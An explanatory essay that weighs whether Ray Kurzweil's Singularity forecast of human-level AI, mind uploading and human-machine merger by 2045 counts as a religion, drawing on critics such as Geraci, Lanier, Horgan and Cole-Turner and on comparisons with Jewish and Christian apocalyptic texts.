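# Is the Singularity a religion? Critiques of Ray Kurzweil's promise of transcendence

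## What Kurzweil predicts, and what calling it a religion can mean

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean the point, around 2045, when he expects people to merge with machine intelligence and change to become too fast to foresee. Kurzweil, now 78, built reading machines for the blind and music synthesisers before he turned to long-range forecasting. He expects technology to end death from ageing, let people copy their minds into computers, and eventually fill the universe with intelligence. His outlook belongs to transhumanism, the view that technology can and should overcome human limits. Critics who have called his forecast a religion since the late 1990s include the novelist Ken MacLeod, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the science journalist John Horgan and the scholar of religion Robert Geraci.

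Kurzweil's own remarks have given critics material for the comparison with religion. *Transcendent Man* (2009), a documentary that Barry Ptolemy made with his cooperation, ends with Kurzweil asking himself, "Does God exist?" Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil* quotes his answer as "I would say, 'Not yet.'" *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014), which collects his remarks on God and spirit, gives the same words with "Well" in front. The answer is a joke, but Kurzweil means something fairly definite by it, and the meaning depends on the rest of his forecast.

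### The forecast, step by step

Kurzweil bases his predictions on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that evolution and technology improve at an exponential rate. He came to it as an inventor, who has to guess what parts will be on the market by the time a product ships. *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a Rolling Stone profile (Kushner, 2009), describes him charting the clock speeds of microprocessors from 1975 and finding that they doubled every three years. Any one technology can run into a physical limit, but Kurzweil argues in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that a new technology takes over whenever an old one gives out, which he says has already happened five times in computing. The podcast network TWiT reports his figure that the number of calculations a constant dollar buys has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or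 one every eighteen months. By extending such a curve, he estimates that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's pace.

The first major date on Kurzweil's curve is 2029, when he expects human-level AI. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he made this prediction in 1999, and that he meant a machine able to do basically anything a human can. His current definition, which he gave to TWiT, is stricter and requires a system to match an expert in every field at the same time.

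Next comes life extension, which is meant to give people more time. Kurzweil wants people to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, puts today's gain at a few months. If it is four months, a person with twenty years left loses eight months of remaining life expectancy each year and dies after thirty years. If the gain rises to twelve months, the loss stops, and above twelve months remaining life expectancy grows. The claim is narrower than the headlines suggest, because on Kurzweil's own account people would still die from accidents, violence and infections, as Gefen (2026) points out in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, so living forever would take more than medicine.

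Kurzweil expects the rest to come from machines inside the body. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports an October 2025 lecture in which he said that in the 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through the capillaries and connect it to the cloud. In the version he gave Kushner, such robots also repair DNA, reverse ageing and scan the brain, so that the person's knowledge and memories can be transferred to a robot or a virtual-reality program. This is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mental pattern into a computer so that the person, or a copy, continues there. Kurzweil compares it to backing up a PC.

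Kurzweil told the MIT audience that by 2045 people will have merged fully with AI and their intelligence will have grown a millionfold. He gave a much smaller figure in an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why there would be a sixteen-year wait after human-level AI, Kurzweil answered that 2045 is when our intelligence becomes a thousand times greater. His date for the thousandfold gain also varies. In a 2026 interview summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he says it will come in the next ten years and calls it his definition of the Singularity, although the summary also reports that he holds to 2045.

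After that, Kurzweil predicts, tiny self-copying machines will turn trees and stones into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and then spread beyond the Earth. He has written that the universe "is not conscious – yet," and he expects that it will be.

*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), keeps both main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger. His date for escape velocity has shifted. In 2009 he told Kushner that the tipping point was fifteen years away, which would have been 2024. On the talk show StarTalk he gave 2029 for those in touch with the technology. In the 2024 book, as Hopewell quotes it, he wrote "around 2030" for the most diligent and informed people. At MIT in 2025 and in interviews in 2026, he said 2032.

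Other people mean less by "Singularity" than Kurzweil does, and some of the dispute over religion comes from mixing the meanings. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) traces the word's popularity to a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who meant the arrival of intelligence greater than ours, which would then drive progress ever faster. Kurzweil added the escape from the biological body, and his fuller version is the one people have called a religion. When the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity on the first of January, they were talking about the pace of change. The AI executives who made similar announcements that year mostly meant the same thing, though Elon Musk and Sam Altman have also said that people will eventually need to merge with computers.

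"Singularitarian" dates from 1991, when Mark Potts, a writer in an early transhumanist circle called the Extropians, used it for anyone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky redefined it as someone who works to bring about the Singularity and make it go well.

### The God behind the joke

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that evolution increases complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity, and love. He observes that people have credited God with all of these qualities in unlimited measure. Evolution moves toward the infinite in each, "albeit never reaching this ideal", as Cannon quotes him. He told the Academy of Achievement much the same, and called evolution a spiritual process with technology as its cutting edge. The picture rests on exponential growth, which eventually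 passes any given number but remains finite at every moment.

Taken strictly, this makes "Not yet" the wrong answer, because if God is an ideal that nothing ever reaches, God will not exist later either. The joke fits better with another passage in the same book, where Kurzweil imagines that intelligence has saturated all the matter and energy in the universe and the universe has become conscious. He writes that this is "about as close to God as I can imagine." So he uses "God" both for an ideal and for a future state of the universe that comes close to it.

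*The Singularity*, an essay in the journal *Cosmos and History*, compares this with the philosopher Hegel's view that God becomes fully actual only as humanity reaches complete self-consciousness. In Kurzweil's version, our machine descendants complete the process. The essay connects both views with theosis, the old Christian idea that human beings can become God-like. It argues that transhumanists draw on this idea whether they know it or not, though it acknowledges that many deny their predictions have any religious content.

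Kurzweil's God did not make the world and does not stand outside it, and these omissions matter as much to the question of religion as what he includes. He also uses "transcend", the word critics tend to seize on, in a this-worldly sense, to mean going beyond the ordinary powers of matter by arranging it well. Strokes of paint become art when put in the right order, just as a pile of components becomes a machine. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he traced this feeling about arranging parts back to the construction toys he had at five.

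### Why a person has to be a pattern

Kurzweil's promise of immortality rests on the same idea about arrangement. He reasons that the body's material is quickly replaced while the person remains, so the pattern must be what persists. A pattern can exist in more than one material, as a tune can exist on tape or on disc. "A person is a mind file," he told Kushner, software that has no backup and dies when the hardware dies. On this view, a backup would let a person survive the death of the body, even in an accident that medicine could not prevent.

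The turnover of matter shows that you can remain yourself without keeping the same atoms, but it does not show that having the same pattern is enough, as immortality by backup requires. A body that replaces its atoms over the years remains one person, whereas a scan could leave two, the original and the copy in the machine. Both would have the same memories up to the scan, but they cannot both be the one person who was scanned. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, told Kushner that he had no idea whether uploading would ever be possible, or whether the result would be conscious in the same way.

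Gradual merger looks safer because it never creates a second copy, but the person may still not survive it. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reports Kurzweil's view that taking machines into our thinking is simply "us expanding who we are", along with the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you. Her warning should especially trouble someone who holds the pattern view, because if I am a pattern, a millionfold expansion of my intelligence replaces most of what I am.

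The idea is hardest to defend when it comes to Kurzweil's plan to re-create his father. Fredric Kurzweil, a composer from Vienna, died of a heart attack in 1970 at 58, and his son has kept fifty boxes of his letters, music and bills. Kurzweil told Kushner that small robots would take DNA from around the grave, and others would go into his own brain and collect his memories of his father. Other people who remember Fredric would contribute their memories, and an AI would combine all this with the contents of the boxes. The result might be anything from an avatar to a working robot. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) objects that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain, let alone how to build an AI that could turn them into a perfect simulation of a dead man.

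The deeper problem, which better scanners would not solve, is that no original is left to scan. Fredric's pattern was lost with his brain, and only traces of it remain, many of them in other people's memories. Kurzweil concedes that the new father may not be the man he mourns, and that if he himself dies too soon, a new Ray rebuilt from his frozen body and belongings may not be the old one either. "If you can do it right, it's worthwhile," he said. That may be so, but he is then promising to make something valuable that resembles the dead, which falls short of bringing them back. He still takes up the idea in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he discusses "After Life" technology that would virtually revive dead people from their data and DNA.

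### What the word "religion" can assert

Whether Kurzweil's forecast counts as a religion depends first on the definition. Under definitions based on content, a religion has gods or other supernatural powers and offers salvation. The forecast partly fits, since it offers rescue from death and a God of sorts at the end of time. But it contains nothing supernatural, and every step is supposed to be engineering.

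The other kind of definition is functional, and counts as a religion whatever gives people meaning, consoles them in the face of death and binds them into a community. Kurzweil sometimes reasons this way himself. In a dialogue in *The Singularity Is Near* he says that "we need a new religion", because a principal role of the old ones was to rationalise death when nobody could do anything about it. His own predictions console him. Near the start of *Transcendent Man* he describes the loneliness of dying as more than he can bear, then says, "So I go back to thinking about how I'm not going to die." They also give him meaning, since he told Kushner that being a Singularitarian is "a view toward life". Community fits least well, because people can read a bestseller and hope its predictions come true without joining any group.

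The functional definition is also broad. Political parties and football clubs can supply meaning and fellowship, so a belief can meet the definition without having anything wrong with it. Cannon, for example, intends no insult when he calls Kurzweil's rhetoric religious. He takes it as evidence that religion is evolving rather than dying out.

Critics who call the Singularity a religion may mean any of three things. The mildest is that the story has a religious form, with the same plot as older stories about the end of the world and the deliverance of the faithful. Anyone can check this by comparing the texts, and Kurzweil has half invited the comparison by posing in a doomsday preacher's sandwich board. But we can't judge from a similar plot whether machines will reach human level by 2029.

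A second claim is that believers hold the forecast on faith, with more confidence than the evidence supports. When Kushner asked Kurzweil whether he could be wrong about the Singularity, he replied that it might take a few years longer, but "I can't really imagine that I'm significantly off." Scientific American complains that he never addresses whether the loss of his father bears on his certainty that the Singularity will come within his lifetime. Such a motive is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but it cannot refute it. Only the arguments and the record of past forecasts can settle this charge, which would be just as damaging if the story did not resemble scripture.

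The third is that the believers behave like a sect, in that they defer to a leader, shun doubters, and give up money and years of their lives. Evidence for this has to come from how people act, and in Kurzweil's case it is thin. Kushner reported that Kurzweil swallowed 150 pills a day, sold his own line of supplements and earned as much as $30,000 for a talk. But selling vitamins to people who hope to live longer is a fairly ordinary business, and Kurzweil struck Kushner as too low-key and reasoned to be a fanatic.

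Lanier's attack in the same profile shows how easily the charges can be confused. He first makes a claim about the story, calling the Singularity "a new religion" and likening it to the coming of the Messiah and to Armageddon. In his next sentence, he makes a claim about believers' state of mind, saying that fanatics always expect the end of time in their own lifetime. Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

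## The comparison with the Rapture and the Apocalypse

The most famous version of the comparison is a joke about "the Rapture for nerds", made by a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The entry *Singularity* in the SF Encyclopedia uses the phrase to sum up the idea. In some Protestant teaching, the Rapture is when Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. People now usually say "the Rapture of the Nerds", the title of a 2012 comic novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross. MacLeod may not have invented the joke. In an online discussion of the 2012 novel, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere. The transhumanists had a similar joke by 1999, when Williams reported in *On our way to the technorapture* that the Extropians used "the technorapture"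 for the strange times they expected by the 2030s.

Calling the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds" is more exact than calling it a religion. A believer who is alive at the Rapture goes to heaven without dying, and Kurzweil hopes to stay alive until medicine can stop him dying of old age. "For nerds" implies that the people who expect to be saved are mostly the people making the prediction. Religious writers have used the comparison for their own purposes. The religious magazine First Things published *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common* in May 2011, the day before the preacher Harold Camping's followers expected the Rapture. It contrasted the jokes about Camping with the respectful coverage that Time and the New York Times had given the Singularity.

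### Geraci's four elements

Robert Geraci's comparison covers the whole story of the end of the world, of which the Rapture is one episode. He calls popular-science writing on AI "Apocalyptic AI" when it has the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the belief that a perfect world in which the saved live transformed will soon replace this corrupt one. His main examples are Kurzweil's books and two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, lists three elements of the ancient belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies so that they can live there. His 2010 book of the same name adds a fourth element, a world divided in two, and lists it first.

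The ancient texts he has in mind include 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In 4 Ezra, a Jewish work from around the end of the first century, an angel tells Ezra that God has made two worlds. Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, or software from hardware, and value only the mind. This is the loosest of the four matches, because the ancient writers mainly divided a corrupt age from a better one to come, and many of them expected people to have bodies in both.

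The comparison works better for alienation. Ezra's angel says that the present age is full of sadness and infirmities. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) quotes Moravec's complaint that the worst part of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". We learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think.

Revelation describes a new heaven and a new earth where there is no more death. In Moravec's version, thinking machines spread across the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought", and in Kurzweil's, the universe wakes up. The order of events is also similar. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) points out that in Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's account,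 robots first keep humanity in a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to Eden, and minds leave biology behind only later.

Finally, people have to change in order to live there. Paul tells the Corinthians that the dead will rise imperishable and the living will be changed. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

The comparison extends to the resurrection of the dead. In 2 Baruch, a Jewish text of about the same age as 4 Ezra, Baruch asks God what form the resurrected dead will have. God answers that the earth will give them back exactly as it received them, so that the living can recognise people they knew. Only then will they change, and the righteous will become like angels. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines future minds with enough computing power to simulate dead people almost perfectly. Williams, reviewing *Robot*, describes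 minds so vast that a passing interest in the human past would be enough for them to replay all of it in living detail. Kurzweil has the same hope on a smaller scale in his plan to re-create his father. In both the ancient and modern accounts, the dead must come back recognisably themselves but better off than before. In 2 Baruch, this happens in two steps. Moravec shares Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern, so for him a copy can count as the person while running on something more durable than flesh.

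In 2 Baruch, the dead return to be judged, and the wicked change for the worse. Moravec and Kurzweil leave out the judgement. In their version nobody is wicked, and the enemy is the human body. This is a large omission, because the old apocalypses were written for people who saw the wicked prosper and wanted to know when God would put it right.

Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares the Singularity with the beliefs of living Christians instead of ancient ones. His closest match is Hal Lindsey, whose bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, sets out a timetable for the end. Lindsey reasoned that the last generation began with the founding of Israel in 1948, so everything could happen "within 40 years or so". In his timetable, the Rapture is followed by seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist. Christ then returns to rule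 for a thousand years, after which he takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with the Singularity at the end of the fifth and the saturation of matter with intelligence in the sixth. He also mentions a speculation that advanced civilisations might create a new universe and leave this one, which reminds Cole-Turner of the Rapture.

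Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that we can know in advance. They differ most over what can rescue people. Lindsey thinks technology mostly magnifies human wickedness and only God can rescue anyone, while Kurzweil thinks technology brings about the rescue and something like God exists only at the end. Kurzweil's optimism is closer to that of the gentler evangelicals Rick Warren and Rob Bell, although neither of them believes that people can engineer their own redemption.

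### Inheritance or shared longing

Geraci thinks the stories match because the later writers inherited the earlier one. In a passage from his 2010 book that Cole-Turner quotes, he writes that Apocalyptic AI "directly borrows its sacred worldview" from apocalyptic Judaism and Christianity. He means that writers such as Moravec, nearly all of whom reject the God of the Bible, took over the expectations of the culture around them rather than working from Revelation itself. He admits that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity, and claims only that we can see the connection in hindsight. That makes his explanation hard to test, which is why his comparison with Japan matters.

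Japan has had much the same robots as the West but a different religious setting. In Shinto, trees, rocks and man-made things can all have *kami*, or sacred power. Geraci reports that Shinto priests often performed rituals when robots arrived at factories in the early days of industrial robotics. Some people had prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura built for the 1928 celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. None of these beliefs or practices involves escaping the body. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, adds that Japanese engineers celebrated the human form in their robots, while American engineers shied away from it. The contrast suggests that religious surroundings influence the hopes people attach to robots.

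I would not put much weight on two countries that differ in so many other ways.

Geraci himself warns against reading too much into Mori's remark, because the Buddha-nature extends to everything and Mori has denied that we can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. The factories also dropped the rituals as the industry grew, according to Tirosh-Samuelson. Much of the Japanese evidence concerns engineers and factory workers, while the Western evidence comes mainly from writers of popular books about the far future, so some of the contrast may come from comparing different kinds of people.

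The rival explanation is that people everywhere want the same things. The sociologist James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, describes transhumanism as a modern expression of "ancient and transcultural aspirations". The Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which is older than any Jewish or Christian apocalypse, is about a king who seeks a way to escape death. Kurzweil takes this view of his own work. In *Transcendent Man* he lists similarities to religion, including eternal life and bringing back the dead. Skepticblog's *The Immortalist* quotes him as saying the overlap is "not accidental because it does reflect the goal of humanity". On this account, religious believers wanted the right things but lacked the means to get them.

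A shared longing explains the hope of escaping death better than it explains why the escape should come in stages, within a generation, and end with the transformation of the whole cosmos. Documentary evidence also links transhumanism as a movement to earlier religious thought. Julian Huxley, the biologist whom Tirosh-Samuelson credits with coining the word in 1957, had published *Religion without Revelation* thirty years earlier. The Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) called on humanity to unite in raising the dead by scientific means, and the Russian Transhumanist Association later adopted his view in its declaration. The evidence about Kurzweil himself is weaker. Tirosh-Samuelson allows that he may not have known Fedorov's theology in detail, and his Jewish parents brought him up as a Unitarian Universalist, a faith far removed from Lindsey's belief in the Antichrist.

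Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing lecturer at the Open University, accepts that the Singularity inherits ideas from religious apocalypses, but thinks Geraci leaves out much of what came with them. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, Ali (2019) objects to Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns" because "our" treats the concerns of a mostly white, male and Western group as everyone's. He also argues that Geraci discusses the wish to leave the body without asking about race, even though skin is one of the main markers of race. He points out that Christian apocalypses had human enemies. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure, and Columbus, influenced by Joachim's ideas, believed he was destined to liberate Jerusalem.

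These points improve the history. Ali also suggests that Apocalyptic AI is a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when others are challenging it. His evidence for this is weaker, since a group's membership and the origins of its ideas do not show what purpose those ideas serve now. He describes race as contributing to the transhumanist project, not as its sole cause. In their introduction to the symposium where Ali's criticism appeared, Geraci and Robinson call it a "powerful remonstrance" and say it shows the importance of critical race theory to their field.

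### From resemblance to disbelief

People often treat the comparison as a reason not to believe Kurzweil. Written out, the argument would go like this:

1. Kurzweil's forecast has the structure of a Jewish or Christian apocalypse.
2. It has that structure because its authors inherited it.
3. Anything with that structure is a religion.
4. Therefore the forecast is not credible.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that religions are not credible. Stross comes close to making the whole argument in *dude you broke the future* (2018), where he writes that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion", mentions that he is a vehement atheist, and drops the Singularity as a way of explaining the world. He also drops it because he sees little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI will arrive soon. Future machines could prove that second reason wrong, but they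 would not change the story's resemblance to Revelation.

Geraci argues for the first two statements and partly for the third. He borrows a definition from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, and Geraci calls it a religious system. He also applies Chidester's term "authentic fake", meaning something fraudulent that still serves real religious functions, such as giving people meaning and a community. Geraci never argues that the forecasts are false, though the term suggests they are. He says that the promises matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect how people think about robots and what governments fund. For example, a 2007 report on nanotechnology by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress cited Kurzweil and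 discussed the Singularity. Geraci wants the religious content of such claims made explicit so that people can debate it.

Tirosh-Samuelson takes a similar position, calling transhumanism a "secularist faith" because it puts religious hopes into secular terms and credits technology with the power to save. She separates the wish to improve human bodies now, which she considers straightforwardly secular, from the hope of immortality in machines, which she finds full of religious themes. She is less careful when she says Kurzweil cultivates a personal cult no different from any guru's, since she gives no evidence that his followers behave as a guru's do.

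Marxism is a good test of whether structure alone makes something a religion. In Marx's account, workers are alienated, a revolution overthrows the old order, and a classless society follows in which people themselves are different. Marxism may even have a similar ancestry. Joachim of Fiore divided history into three ages, and Ali finds the same pattern in Marxism. Some people do call Marxism a religion, and under a functional definition they may be right. But calling it a religion does not settle whether capitalism tends towards crisis, which is a question about profits, wages and investment.

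In the 1980s, scientists warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Revelation also describes fire, darkness and famine, and Geraci and Robinson note that people commonly use "apocalypse" for nuclear war. If predicting a frightening end of the world were enough to make a religion, the nuclear winter warning would be one. On Geraci's stricter account it is not, because the scientists promised no perfect new world and no transformed people to live in it. Lindsey read the Bible's fire and brimstone as a prophecy of nuclear weapons, which were real whether or not they fitted his timetable.

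Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. According to Tirosh-Samuelson, Fedorov's hope of raising the dead and governing the universe inspired several leading scientists in Russian space exploration. Their rockets flew, so anyone who had dismissed space travel because of Fedorov's theology would have been wrong. Origins can still matter, though. Someone who is sure of the Singularity only because it feels like the heaven of their childhood should become less sure on noticing this, since they would have that feeling whether or not the forecast was true. But Kurzweil also offers measurements of computing power and cost, which critics need to address separately.

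In an e-mail quoted in *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), Kurzweil calls any comparison of the Singularity to religion "incorrect", because religions began in pre-scientific times and rest on faith. But he himself calls for a new religion in *The Singularity Is Near*. It would keep only two principles, respect for human consciousness, which comes from the old faiths, and the importance of knowledge, which comes from the arts and sciences. He is willing to share religion's aims but objects to the suggestion that he reaches his beliefs in the same way. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, says in the 2011 article that the Singularity gives non-religious people "the same comforting idea that heaven offers". Both men could be right, since a forecast can be comforting and still rest on evidence.

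Lincoln Cannon, who has led the Mormon Transhumanist Association, uses the label without meaning any insult. Mormons already believe that humans can progress towards godhood, so he has less reason than most to mind the comparison. He calls himself religious but rejects blind faith, recommending instead a trust that reflects both how little we know and how far we can shape the future. His view is a reply to anyone who thinks that calling a belief religious is enough to discredit it. It is also a challenge to Kurzweil, because someone whose trust takes account of their ignorance will find it hard to be sure of a date like 2045.

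## The charge that belief outruns the evidence

### Lanier and Kurzweil on software

Jaron Lanier called his colleagues' hopes a dogma nine years before he told Kushner that the Singularity was a new religion. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) named the dogma cybernetic totalism and divided it into six beliefs. The first four are that patterns of information offer the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture. The fifth is that Moore's law, the trend by which computing power at a given price doubles about every 18 months, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.

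The sixth belief is an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world as we know it. It holds that biology and physics will merge with computer science, until living things and matter are as easy to change as software is supposed to be. Computers are improving so fast that they will overwhelm every other process, including people. Perhaps around 2020, they will reach a new "criticality" and transform life on Earth. After that, being human will be either impossible or unlike anything we can now know. Lanier asked readers to judge his case against this belief separately from his more provocative views on the other five.

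Lanier argued that believers confuse ideal computers with real ones. Ten years earlier, he had owned a laptop that took about an hour to index its files. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight to do the same job. Many problems take much more than twice as long when they double in size, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Large programs also accumulate old code that newer code has to work around. Lanier called the underlying fault brittleness and wrote that "software breaks before it bends." Before computers could design their own successors, someone would have to write the program that started the process, and he saw no evidence that anyone could. He didn't expect software to evolve that ability either, because whatever changes fast seems to change only a little. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a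 very long time to become owls.

Lanier's other complaint is moral. He too expected huge and sudden changes from technology, but he held individual people responsible for them and thought that treating technology as autonomous excuses them. That is a reason to dislike the belief in a fated future, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

Lanier refused to place computers inside the "circle of empathy", his term for the beings we treat as near-equals, and admitted that this decision "rests on my particular faith". The admission weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because everyone has to draw that circle somewhere, and Lanier thought no proof could settle where. A predicted date for superhuman machines, by contrast, can be checked when it arrives.

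In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for being too absorbed in today's difficulties to see where a field is going. His example was the human genome. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it. They heard that the whole genome would take fifteen years, and they thought it would take hundreds. At a constant pace it would have taken ten thousand years, but if output doubled every year, the work would be finished in the fourteenth.

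Lanier had also asked, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. He pointed out that dinosaurs also kept getting bigger, and that a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants as big as the universe. Kurzweil answered that greater size may or may not help an animal, while cheaper computing always helps, and that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trend clearer. This is a good defence of the computing graphs, but it does less for his broader curve, which runs from early life to modern technology and depends on which events someone chooses as milestones.

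Kurzweil conceded more about software than his tone suggests. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Over thirty years, those rates make programmers 32 times as productive and improve processors' price-performance about a billionfold. He therefore proposed studying the brain's several hundred regions and copying their methods, rather than writing a mind line by line. He also proposed using "self-organizing" techniques such as neural networks, which develop complex behaviour that their designers never specify. He cited the genome as a precedent, since by his estimate it contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet produces a brain with 100 trillion connections.

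He also corrected Lanier's date, expecting adequate hardware by 2020, the software by about 2030 and the Singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050. He denied that any particular story of the century was inevitable, but he held that evolution would keep up its exponential pace, which would leave people little say in what happens.

### Horgan and the neural code

John Horgan objects that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which the brain's electrical pulses become perceptions, memories and intentions. He made this argument in *The consciousness conundrum* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) and updated the article as *The Singularity and the Neural Code* (Scientific American, 2016). Without knowing this code, singularitarians often estimate the brain's power by counting pulses. A quadrillion connections, each handling ten pulses a second, make ten quadrillion operations a second, a figure some supercomputers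 had already passed.

Horgan illustrates the problem with two strings of pulses and gaps, 010101 and 100011. They mean the same thing if the brain only counts pulses, since each contains three, but different things if timing matters. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspects that genes and hormones also process information, in which case the usual estimate could be too low by many orders of magnitude. Rose also imagines a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus. He argues that it could not reveal what he feels, because his response depends on his whole history, including a bus that nearly ran him over when he was a child.

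Rose's example does not fully support Horgan's conclusion that a mind is too complex to extract and transfer, because you can copy a disc without understanding the program on it. But you have to know which features to copy, and if Rose is right, a record of pulses and connections would leave some of them out. So uploading is a hope, as Horgan says. Horgan rejects the Singularity as a whole, but his argument does not count against machines that reach human-level intelligence without imitating a brain.

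Horgan's shorter pieces are angrier. His 2009 essay "Science Cult", which Scientific American quotes, warned of "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". The next year, the New York Times ran a long article listing Kurzweil's distinguished admirers. Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. This reply works well against admirers who are celebrities or investors, but less well against those judging progress in their own field.

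In the same article, Horgan used Kurzweil's favourite example to argue against him. Geneticists had finished the genome roughly on schedule, but ten years after the first draft, medicine had seen little of the promised benefit. Both men were right about the genome. Reading it was a problem of handling information, which got cheaper very quickly, while curing diseases required an understanding of biology that grew more slowly. Horgan also mocked Kurzweil for arguing that the brain must be manageable because its design fits in a small genome. The biologist PZ Myers made a similar attack. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes Kurzweil's reply, in which he denied ever proposing to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He meant to use brain scans and studies of neurons.

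Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, defends the Singularity against Horgan by arguing that religious immortality rests only on yearning, while technological immortality rests on scientific possibilities. Horgan partly concedes this when he says that cracking the neural code might make uploading real. The argument clears Kurzweil of pseudoscience but doesn't support a date for the Singularity, because something can be possible for centuries before anyone does it.

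### Philosophers on faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) use a scheme that classifies why people believe in important, unseen things. Some believe because of a reasoned argument, some because of observations, and fideists believe on faith without either. They find neither kind of support for the Singularity, so they class its believers as fideists, and they doubt that anyone should take fideism seriously in science or engineering. The final version, written with Paul Bello for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), makes clear that the Singularity may still happen even if people have no good grounds for believing in it.

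This is the clearest statement of the charge because it does not involve scripture or psychology. It is also based on the evidence available at the time, so new evidence can overturn it.

In the same collection, Diane Proudfoot asks whether the promise of living on as software is science or faith, and compares it with Julian Huxley's hope in 1957 that knowledge would free human life from its "miserable frustrations". Even if the engineering worked, the promise of uploading would remain partly a matter of faith, because an upload would say it had survived whether or not you had.

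The neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín, reviewing *The Singularity Is Nearer* in Nature in 2024, objected that Kurzweil predicts humanity's future from the evolution of information alone. Huxley's *The Gospel According to Kurzweil*, an article in an online almanac, summarises the wider complaint as one about a pseudo-religion disguised as technoscience, which offers progress in exchange for extinction. In *The false religion of transhumanism*, Gómez-Marín calls the movement a death cult because it would sacrifice our species for a better-equipped successor. This last objection is about whether anyone should want this future, and someone could agree with him completely and still think it likely.

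### Do forecasters save themselves?

If wishful thinking drives the forecasts, the predicted dates should fall within the forecasters' own lifetimes. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum editorial, Glenn Zorpette complained that Singularitarians expect their breakthroughs within "a period so conveniently short" that they can hope never to die. For a talk in 1993, Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case.

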